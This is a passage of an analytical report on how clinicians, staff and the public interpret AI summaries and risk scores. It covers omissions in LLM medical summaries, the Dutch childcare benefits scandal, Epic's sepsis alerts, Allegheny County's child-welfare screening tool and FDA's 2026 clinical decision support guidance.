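The emergency figures describe GPT-4, an old model from 2023, but newer models still leave things out. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, summarise 25 hospital stays, then used software to suggest ten possible omissions in each summary. At least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful. Reviewers who get no such suggestions may therefore undercount omissions.

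Products already on sale make similar mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. Of 565 notes, 31% had at least one verified failure. Two of the three products wrote up a physical examination for telephone consultations.

Some errors in summaries overstate what was said. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, the model wrote several times that a patient had received a drug when the doctors on the phone had said only that they were considering it or had it ready. Raters noted omissions, including laboratory tests and relevant history, more often than plain inaccuracies. They also praised the summaries for leaving out parts of the call that the receiving team didn't need.

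Clinicians leave things out too, so it would be unfair to measure AI summaries against a perfect human summary. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, raters preferred the AI's summary overall in 25 of 70 cases, and one clinician's summary had a significant omission. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, though this is a strict test because a good note doesn't repeat everything a patient says.

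### Answers about the news

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries to test how well AI assistants summarise the news. Journalists assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity's answers to questions about current affairs in 14 languages.

EBU reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini raised the average for sourcing problems. According to the full report by EBU and BBC, 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

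The assistants had improved a little. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the share of answers to questions about BBC news with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%. These products have all changed since 2025, so the percentages are out of date. Broadcasters also have a stake in how assistants credit their work, which may have made the journalists stricter about attribution, although readers do depend on attribution to check an answer.

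### Why a gap is harder to find than a false statement

If the summary had wrongly stated that the patient takes blood thinners, the error would be dangerous because it would make a clot seem less likely. But the doctor could check that specific claim against the medication list or ask the patient. The omission of the swollen calf is harder to catch because nothing in the summary points to it. To find it, she would have to read the record, decide which facts matter and compare them with the summary, which is the work the summary was meant to save her.

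Software has the same difficulty. Doctors can't recheck every note, so suppliers often use a second language model as a judge to check the note against its source and flag problems. Fox and colleagues tested such judges on 500 pairs of notes that were identical except that one note in each pair had a fact removed, added or altered.

A judge succeeded if it gave the flawed note the lower score, so guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight designs, judges succeeded on 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered facts, but only on 50% to 63% of those with omissions. Fox and colleagues think this is because a model asked "is anything missing?" has no text to check.

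People may not share this weakness of finding omissions harder to spot. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed notes with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. But those physicians had the job of finding errors, and the comparison doesn't show whether they found many. A doctor who reads a summary because she has no time for the record is in a worse position to notice omissions than a reviewer who knows what the note should contain.

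### What readers infer from the wording

A language model's internal probability for an answer is often a better guide to whether the answer is right than the text it writes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the difference with 301 people recruited online. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right without seeing the model's own probability for it.

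The first experiments used the models' ordinary explanations. The table gives the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing:

| Model | Model's own probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only a little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions probably exaggerated this overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure of, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, so someone used to a more reliable assistant would naturally guess too high.

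In the next experiments, the explanations opened with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Readers' confidence closely followed the certainty these phrases expressed. It also rose with length, although people who read the long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who read a single line. A supplier could make its summaries more convincing just by making them longer.

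When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the phrase matched the model's probability, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. So readers can learn something from the tone if developers tie it to a calculated score. The readers' own answers did not become more accurate, though, because they knew too little about the subjects to improve on a doubtful answer. A doctor who reads "I am not sure" can get more information by examining the patient again.

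These were old models answering exam and trivia questions, and a tone tied to a score also has the score's faults. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), published AUROC values for models' confidence in their answers to realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's example of such imperfect separation between correct and incorrect answers, a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

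This is also a problem for highlighting, where the software colours the passages it is least sure of. To catch errors that thoroughly, it would have to colour more than half of the correct statements too, and readers would soon ignore the colour. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) summarise several experiments on highlighting and on written expressions of doubt in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, and conclude that some kinds of uncertainty information helped people rely on a model appropriately and others didn't. Highlighting can't help with the swollen calf, because the summary has no passage about it to colour.

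### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues ran an experiment of their own with 308 American adults recruited online. Participants answered hard yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Its text came from ChatGPT and Perplexity in 2024. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither:

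| What came with the answer | Participants right when Theta was right | Participants right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether or not it was right. Sources made them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, even though most participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who had opened a source still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't. The people who opened sources may also have been more careful to begin with.

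Adding an explanation to the sources is worthwhile only if the tool is accurate. Theta was right 50% of the time, and participants scored about the same with sources alone (53%) as with sources and an explanation (52%). If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have scored 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. But with both, they would also have accepted more of Theta's remaining errors.

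Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent wrong ones. The contradictions occurred naturally and on only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. If the effect is real, a contradiction is a useful warning, but most participants missed or disregarded it.

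A language model's summary can hide disagreements between notes. Suppose a doctor wrote that a patient's legs were normal, and a nurse found a swollen calf six hours later. The disagreement is a reason to examine the leg again. If the model summarizes both notes as "no leg swelling on examination", the summary is easier to read but omits the nurse's finding, which is the most useful clue in the record.

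### The reader's confidence in herself

Reading a summary instead of a record may also affect how well people judge their own work. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) gave people diagnostic decisions to make with different amounts of help. Some help took over part of the remembering, and some took over part of the judgement. People's confidence matched their accuracy best when they worked without help. They became overconfident when they handed over judgement, and underconfident when they handed over both memory and judgement.

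The doctor's tool could do both jobs, since it collects the facts and names a diagnosis. Based on these results, she might then doubt her own view more than she should. Cheatle and Banks describe underconfidence as a known driver of automation bias, so she might also defer to the tool too easily.

Other experiments have mostly found overconfidence. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), 246 people used AI on 20 logic problems from the LSAT. They scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately, so training staff in how AI works may not solve this problem.

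The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a more extreme result from French and Italian researchers. When AI advice was available, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. People trusted wrong answers, so the experiment shows how bad advice affects them but doesn't measure how often a good tool would give it.

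### Volunteers and professionals

The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues had 609 participants in total, all recruited online. The participants answered quiz and exam questions, and their answers affected no one else. Most lacked the knowledge to correct the model, though a professional might have it.

In the studies of medical records, clinicians mainly served as raters who searched for errors in summaries, often of patients they had never treated. Their counts are good evidence of how often summaries contain errors, but only weakly indicate whether a busy doctor would notice them.

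There is even less evidence about analysts. In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States review research on how people respond to uncertainty in the output of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current chatbots. They conclude that nobody knows how analysts interpret information about this uncertainty. They propose to interview analysts at four national laboratories but had not begun when they published the report, so it has no original findings about analysts.

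A study by Dhami and colleagues compared words with visual displays of probability in intelligence analysis. Analysts responded slightly more to the words, but their responses were inconsistent in every format. This is a reason to doubt that professionals would read a model's tone reliably.

The Japanese hospital tried its summaries in a real workflow, but it counted errors in the text, not decisions about patients. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a pilot that comes closest to how a doctor would use a summary. Physicians reviewed heart failure patients' charts with AI summaries that linked key details to the original documents. Those who relied on the summaries often finished faster, with no loss of accuracy.

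### Links from each sentence to its source

Links like these are the main safeguard against errors in a written summary, and developers can produce them in several ways. In the heart failure study, the software first searched the record for answers to a fixed set of questions about the disease, then wrote the summary from the answers it extracted. Because each answer came from a known document, the software could link each detail in the summary to its source.

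Another way is to write the summary first and then search the record for the passage most similar to each sentence. This is easier to add to an existing tool, but a similar passage may not support the sentence. For example, a search could link "started on a blood thinner" in the summary to "consider starting a blood thinner" in the record. A developer can also tell the model to insert references as it writes, but the model may cite the wrong document or one that doesn't exist.

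A good link opens at the exact passage, so the doctor can check a sentence in seconds. She can find that a drug was only under consideration, that a test result is three years old, or that a detail has no basis in the record. But this helps only if the link is correct and she opens it. Kim and colleagues found that people were more confident in their answers when sources were present, even when Theta was wrong, and several participants wrote that links alone made an answer more credible.

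Each link starts from a sentence in the summary, so the doctor can't use the links to find what the summary left out. The summary doesn't mention the calf, so there is no link to click for it. If she opened every link, she would find passages confirming that all three sentences in the summary are true, and she would probably end up more certain of pneumonia than before.

To find omissions, the software has to start from the record. The detector built by Lin and colleagues does this in two steps. They trained it on 5,000 past hospital stays to predict which sentences in a record a doctor would include in a summary. For a new patient, it ranks every sentence in the record, takes the top 100, and asks a language model whether the summary covers each one:

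possible omissions = (100 highest-ranked sentences) ∩ (sentences the summary does not cover)

The check takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents. Out of ten suggestions per summary, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions with the trained detector, compared with 3.3 when a language model did the ranking instead.

Fox and colleagues also got better results by replacing the open question with a list. Their software lists the facts in the transcript, then checks the note for each one. One version flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete notes. Another flagged 25% and 3%, respectively. Both missed most of the notes with omissions, and they did especially badly when some trace of the missing fact remained elsewhere in the note. Fox and colleagues developed these methods, and the lead author gives a company address, so an independent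 test would be useful.

A detector trained on doctors' old summaries will also learn the doctors' habits. If they rarely mentioned nurses' observations, the detector may rank the swollen calf too low to check.

The missing blood test is even harder to detect. If nobody ordered it, the record may not mention it, in which case software that compares the record with the summary will find no difference. Somebody has to list beforehand what the record of such a patient should contain. The fixed questions in the heart failure study could serve as that list, since the summary could show an unanswered question as "no result on file". But for a patient with suspected pneumonia, this would work only if the list included a question about clots.

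## Deployed tools in which staff saw mainly a score

A wrong score in a deployed tool can deprive a family of its income, delay treatment for a deadly infection or leave a child in danger, whereas a volunteer who trusts a bad answer in an experiment loses a few cents at most. The Dutch tax authorities, hundreds of American hospitals and a county child-welfare hotline have all given staff risk scores. Some of the harm that followed came from bad models or harsh rules, and a better display would not have prevented it.

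### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and reclaims any excess later. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, began using a "risk classification model" to find incorrect applications. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an Amnesty International report based largely on inquiries by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and a parliamentary committee, describes how the model worked.

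The model had several dozen risk factors. Each factor that an application matched added points, and the total was the application's risk score. The model came from comparing past correct and incorrect applications, so a new application scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant.

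The civil servant received no information about why an application had scored high. She couldn't tell whether the points came from an apparent mistake on the form or from the applicant's lack of Dutch citizenship, which was one of the risk factors that raised scores.

Her review also came too late to prevent the first harm, because payments stopped as soon as the model selected a family. Staff then requested more evidence from the parents, but those who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. Amnesty International reports that the authorities consistently refused to explain their decisions. Even a reviewer who wanted to explain could have told parents little if she didn't know why the model had selected their file.

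A reviewer could label a parent a fraudster for even the smallest error. The authorities could reclaim all earlier benefits, easily tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own share. The scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021, and by that June 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

The model should not have used citizenship to score people, and the display should have shown the reviewer that it did. Showing this might not have changed much, though, because officials also searched their records by nationality themselves. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. A reviewer who shared their attitude could have taken "not a Dutch citizen" as a good reason for suspicion. But a colleague with doubts, a parent or a judge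 could at least have objected to a written reason.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a sepsis model that gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

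Hospitals present the score in different ways. *Alert to Action* describes how the Ochsner health system sorted patients into four risk categories, showed pop-up alerts only for the top two, and added a checklist with a timer. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, pop-ups are the most common form of alert. Scores on a dashboard interrupt people less but are easier to overlook.

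The best-known evaluation of the original model is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which applied it to 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. With an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%). It flagged 6,971 stays, of which only about 12% involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Even when the model correctly flagged sepsis, doctors often didn't need the warning, since only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time.

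These are faults of the model. For 1,709 patients the score stayed low, so no display could have drawn attention to them. Because the researchers left out stays in which staff could have received live alerts, the figures don't measure how anyone responded to a screen.

Epic, the model's developer, disputed the result. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it reduces false positives. A higher threshold would also miss at least as many cases as a lower one.

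The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, but doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests that the score may partly have reflected the doctors' own suspicions. A doctor who saw only a rising number could mistake it for a second opinion. If the screen had shown that the score rose after her antibiotic order, she would have known to give it less weight.

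Staff did notice when there were too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses complained. Alerts had jumped even though hospitals had fewer patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The model may have become less accurate, or the remaining patients may have been sicker. Either way, the nurses could tell that there were more alarms than they could answer. It would have been much harder for them to notice that the model was missing patients, since a missed case produces no alarm.

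The original model also did poorly in later tests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two Texas emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

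### The current sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same places, so the 2021 figures no longer describe Epic's current product. They still matter to some patients because more than 100 organisations still had the old version in August 2025. At that time, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

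To compare the four systems, the researchers found the threshold at which the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases in each:

| Health system | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients excluded because they had no blood count in the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 10% |
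| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20% |

At these thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan or Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A nurse who changed jobs would have to relearn the scale. The last column matters because Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, nearly a third of sepsis patients therefore had no reliable score before they met the criteria for sepsis. A screen that showed a low score for one of these patients, without mentioning the missing test, could falsely reassure a doctor.

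The number of false alarms depends on how researchers count them. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local tuning on 31,951 stays in the Boston area, while staff could not see the scores. At a threshold of 25, they found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each stay once, and 24 when they counted each prediction. Nurses see alerts one at a time, so the second ratio may be closer to their experience.

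Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because later, correct alerts were muted after early false alarms. They also point out that the score, which runs from 0 to 100, is not a probability, so a 25 doesn't mean a 25% chance of sepsis. A nurse couldn't tell this from the number alone.

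### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. They have the caller's account and a database with hundreds of items about the family, including criminal records and earlier contact with child welfare. In August 2016 the county added the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses these items into one score from 1 to 20.

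For each child, the tool predicted the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home and the chance that someone would report a concern about the child again. It converted each prediction to a rank from 1 to 20 and showed the worker only the highest rank. A 15 could therefore refer to the baby or the teenager, and to removal or another report. The screen gave no reasons for the score. If any child's rank for removal was 18 or more, the screen also showed the label "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

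For a time, many of these scores were wrong. A fault made database queries return zeros, so scores could leave out a family's history. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study what workers do with a wrong score. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction and recalculated what each score should have been.

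The workers used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They investigated 66% of the cases shown with the label, but only 57% of those shown with it by mistake.

Workers did even better with scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those who should have scored higher, and about 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families largely agreed, offering services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high, which they clearly discounted only at the top of the scale.

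The workers may not have known that the scores were wrong. A worker who read about a family's earlier cases in the database would tend to agree with the correct score, because that score used the same history. She could do this for months without suspecting a fault in the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have found the fault if the screen had listed the data behind each score. A worker who saw "earlier reports: 0" beside a family with six earlier reports would have known at once that something was broken.

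They also suggest that such a list could have done harm, because workers might have trusted it and stopped reading the database. This is plausible, since people who got a written explanation in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment opened fewer of the original documents.

### What made correction possible

Based on their analysis and conversations with the county's staff, De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that access to the calls and the database was a key reason workers could make up for the fault. The caller's account came from outside the tool, and the database still had the correct history when the tool's copy did not. The workers also had time to read the data and had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. People hired since then may never have had to read a family's record without a score, so they may be less able to correct a bad one.

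For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami and colleagues interviewed child-welfare workers who used this tool and watched them make decisions. The workers couldn't see how the model produced the score, so they judged it using information about the family that the model lacked and their beliefs about what the model could and couldn't do. They knew that the model predicted events over the coming months and years, while they often had to decide whether a child was safe now. Pressure from the organisation also affected how far they followed the score.

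The Dutch reviewers and the Allegheny workers both had to act on a score without reasons, but the results were very different, so the missing reasons can't fully explain the Dutch scandal. The comparison doesn't show how much the missing reasons contributed, because almost everything else differed too. The Dutch reviewers worked under rules that punished small mistakes severely, and the families they investigated had already lost their payments.

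To isolate the effect of the display, researchers would need to compare staff who use the same model under the same rules but see different screens. None of these cases includes such a comparison. A county could arrange one by showing the reasons for each score to half of its call workers. This trial wouldn't require giving workers wrong scores on purpose, which De-Arteaga and colleagues note would be unethical.

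Case reports are also a poor guide to how often such problems occur. The Dutch model became famous because of a political scandal, and the Allegheny fault is public because the county chose to be open about it. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that technical faults of this kind are not uncommon but are rarely disclosed.

### Detail that makes a forecast look certain

Showing people more information doesn't always make them more careful. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) reports on a study by Paul Leonardi and Virginia Leavell of two regional planning organisations in the western United States. The researchers, who call the organisations Ocean and Mountain, interviewed people 110 times and observed for more than 72 hours. Both organisations used UrbanSim, software that simulates how an area will develop over 20 years, down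 to single plots of land.

Ocean's planners showed the public as much as they could, using 3D graphics, emphasising how detailed the data was and speaking of what "will happen". Their audiences began to treat the simulation as the future itself and saw little need for planners to interpret it. Mountain's planners used ordinary charts, left out much of the detail and presented the software as one tool among several. Their audiences still saw the forecasts as uncertain.

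Ocean added a different kind of detail from reasons and missing data, so this need not contradict the case for showing those. A 3D picture of a street in 20 years' time shows the predicted future in more detail but doesn't show how likely the prediction is to be right, much like changing "pneumonia, 80%" to "pneumonia, 80.37%". The study didn't test the effect of showing how far off earlier forecasts had been.

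The two organisations may have differed in other ways that affected their audiences. The researchers studied how much certainty people felt and whether planners kept their authority, so their findings don't show whether Mountain made better plans. One of Mountain's modellers said of policymakers, "I give them what they want." A drawback of Mountain's approach is that it limited the public's part in the modelling, so a resident would have had a harder time challenging an assumption in the forecast.

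### Why organisations like a single number

A single score saves time. Hotline staff can't read hundreds of data items during every call, and hospital doctors can't reassess every patient every 15 minutes.

A score also lets an organisation rank cases, which matters when there are more than staff can handle. A list of reasons might help a worker judge one case, but it can't rank a hundred. Allegheny County investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it lacked the resources to investigate more, but the score changed which families it investigated.

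Managers may value a number because they can defend it. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (2020) describes significant pressure on American child-welfare agencies to make their decisions systematic and to show that they are unbiased and evidence-based. It adds that most policymakers see algorithmic decisions as the height of objectivity. After a child is hurt, a manager can defend "the score was 4" more easily than "the caller didn't sound worried". That defence is weak if the score is flawed, though, and a Dutch official could have cited a score that counted citizenship against people.

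Scores are useful for audits, too. Because Allegheny County had records of the displayed scores, researchers could compare them with the correct ones and measure the fault's effects. But an organisation can store a score and use it to sort its cases without making it the main thing staff see when they open a file.

### How a threshold becomes the decision

A score by itself is only advice. Its influence depends on what the organisation does when the score is high, and on how hard it is for staff to do something else:

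| Tool | High score | What followed | What it took to depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits model | Among the highest | Payments stopped and a civil servant reviewed the file | Parents had to prove that they were entitled to the money |
| Epic model at Michigan Medicine | 6 or more | Staff got an alert | A clinician's own judgement |
| Allegheny screening tool | 18 or more for removal | The county expected an investigation | A supervisor's approval |

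In Allegheny, workers could follow the label on their own but had to persuade their supervisor to go against it. That makes agreeing easier, especially on a busy day, and can encourage automation bias. Workers still used their own judgement and declined to investigate about a third of the labelled cases.

A default of this kind can also do good. The county wanted to keep anyone from dismissing the highest-risk cases too lightly. After the county introduced the tool, the share of investigations that ended without services for the family fell from 63% to 56%, though other differences between the two periods may have contributed.

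The Dutch authorities set another threshold that left no room for judgement. If a parent with the fraud label had to repay more than €3,000, the authorities automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether there had been any intent. The parent then lost the right to repay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, the authorities used this threshold solely to process thousands of requests faster. It affected poorer families most, because they received larger benefits and so had more to repay.

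Targets can have a similar effect. The tax authorities had to show that their new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their cost, which gave them a reason to judge a high-scoring file fraudulent whether or not it was.

Reviewing a fixed number of files is less obviously harmful, but it can make "high risk" misleading. Suppose an office reviews the 500 highest-scoring of 10,000 applications each year, and in the first year 100 of those 500 contain serious errors. The next year, a clearer form halves the number of errors. The reviewer still sees 500 files labelled "high risk", but only 50 contain serious errors, so the number of families suspected for nothing rises from 400 to 450.

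The office could instead print "about 1 in 10 files like this one contains a serious error" at the top of each file. A manager who read that would find it hard to justify stopping payments to all 500 families before anyone had looked at their files.

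## What rules require users to be able to see

Rules on decision-support tools mostly require developers to make information available. Few address whether users open it, although people in experiments often did not open the details.

### Which tools FDA regulates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. FDA published its interpretation of the exemption in 2022, loosened it on 6 January 2026, and reissued it on 29 January as *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to a note reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consulting firm's transcript, the reissue was a minor correction that deleted a reference to time-critical decisions.

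The guidance isn't binding, but the four criteria it interprets are law. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all of them:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory-testing devices, or patterns and signals from systems such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
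3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The pneumonia tool would fail the first criterion if it analysed the X-ray, but it could use the radiologist's written report. FDA gives an example of software that is acceptable if it meets the fourth criterion: a tool that lists diagnostic and treatment options for adults with pneumonia symptoms.

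A tool that doesn't qualify for the exemption can still be sold as a medical device, but its maker may first need FDA's permission. A developer who concludes that a tool is exempt doesn't have to ask FDA to confirm it.

### What clinicians must be able to review

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends four kinds of information and distinguishes between what can go in the labelling, which includes written material such as a manual, and what belongs in the tool's output:

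| Information | Where it can appear |
|---|---|
| The tool's purpose, intended users and intended patients | Software or labelling |
| The inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Software or labelling |
| How the developers built and tested the algorithm, with the data and results | Software or labelling |
| Relevant facts about this patient, and unknowns such as missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | The software's output |

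The missing blood test belongs in the last row, so a general warning in the manual that results may be incomplete wouldn't be enough. But the output can extend over several screens. FDA also wants developers to avoid information overload by prioritizing the information most relevant to the decision and making further detail available. This is progressive disclosure, although FDA doesn't use the term.

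If a test that could change the diagnosis is missing, that fact is highly relevant to the decision, so a developer who followed this advice would show it on the first screen. But FDA gives no method for ranking facts, and a developer could argue that the diagnosis and its score come first.

Two of FDA's examples show how a tool can fail the fourth criterion. One tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It doesn't adequately disclose which information it takes from the patient's record, whether its developers tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced its advice. The other tool ranks treatments for depression but doesn't provide the full studies behind the ranking or identify which of them best match the patient.

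In both examples, the clinician can't get the information at all. FDA gives no example of a tool that fails because the information is somewhere clinicians never look. The legal test concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a detail layer that nobody opens could probably pass. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing, which could reveal this problem, but it doesn't say how many clinicians should find the information.

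### When there is no time to look

FDA holds that a tool for time-critical decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. It adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is therefore a medical device, even if its developer explains the basis for each alarm in detail.

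The 2022 guidance placed this exclusion under the third criterion. It has since moved to the fourth, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). The move has little practical effect, but the new position fits the reason for the exclusion better.

The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA still doesn't define "time-critical". FDA's examples suggest it depends on the patient's condition. A tool that predicts heart trouble within 24 hours remains regulated, while one that predicts it over a longer period may not be. FDA also treats advice on acute back pain after an injury differently from advice on chronic back pain.

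But a doctor can be short of time even when the patient's condition isn't urgent. A family doctor with a full waiting room may have no more time to read about a chronic illness than the hospital doctor has for the woman with the cough. In its examples of acceptable tools, FDA assumes that clinicians will have enough time and training to understand the evidence, but nobody has to measure whether they do.

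### Risk scores and single recommendations

In 2022 FDA read the third criterion strictly. Two of its officials explained in *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Fulmer and Paulsen, 2022) that software could offer a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a specific diagnosis or course of treatment. The 2022 guidance also counted a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, so a tool that displayed one failed the criterion.

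The 2026 guidance drops the sentence about risk scores. FDA still says that a specific output fails the third criterion, but it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. Its examples include a prediction of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and estimates of the risk of death after a lung transplant. Faruq and Deoras list both as failing the third criterion. These tools are therefore still legally devices, and FDA could resume enforcement without action by Congress.

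A diagnostic tool can show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". For the woman with the cough, heart failure at 11% and a clot at 7% don't seem improbable enough. On that reading, the tool should show the list, which is also better for her doctor.

Covington makes a reasonable case for the change. The old rule seemed to require a list of options even when only one was appropriate, which could conflict with good clinical practice. Adding inappropriate options would give the doctor more to read and might make a bad option look acceptable. Another law firm, King & Spalding, had already objected in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) that FDA was adding conditions to the third criterion that Congress never wrote. Both firms were writing for clients, who may benefit from lighter regulation, but that doesn't make the argument against adding options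 wrong.

The blog post *Clinical decision support* (2026) warns that more sophisticated software can now operate without FDA oversight if its makers present it as "support" and explain it well enough, even though explanations vary in quality and automation bias is real. Covington also notes that FDA doesn't explain how to decide when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

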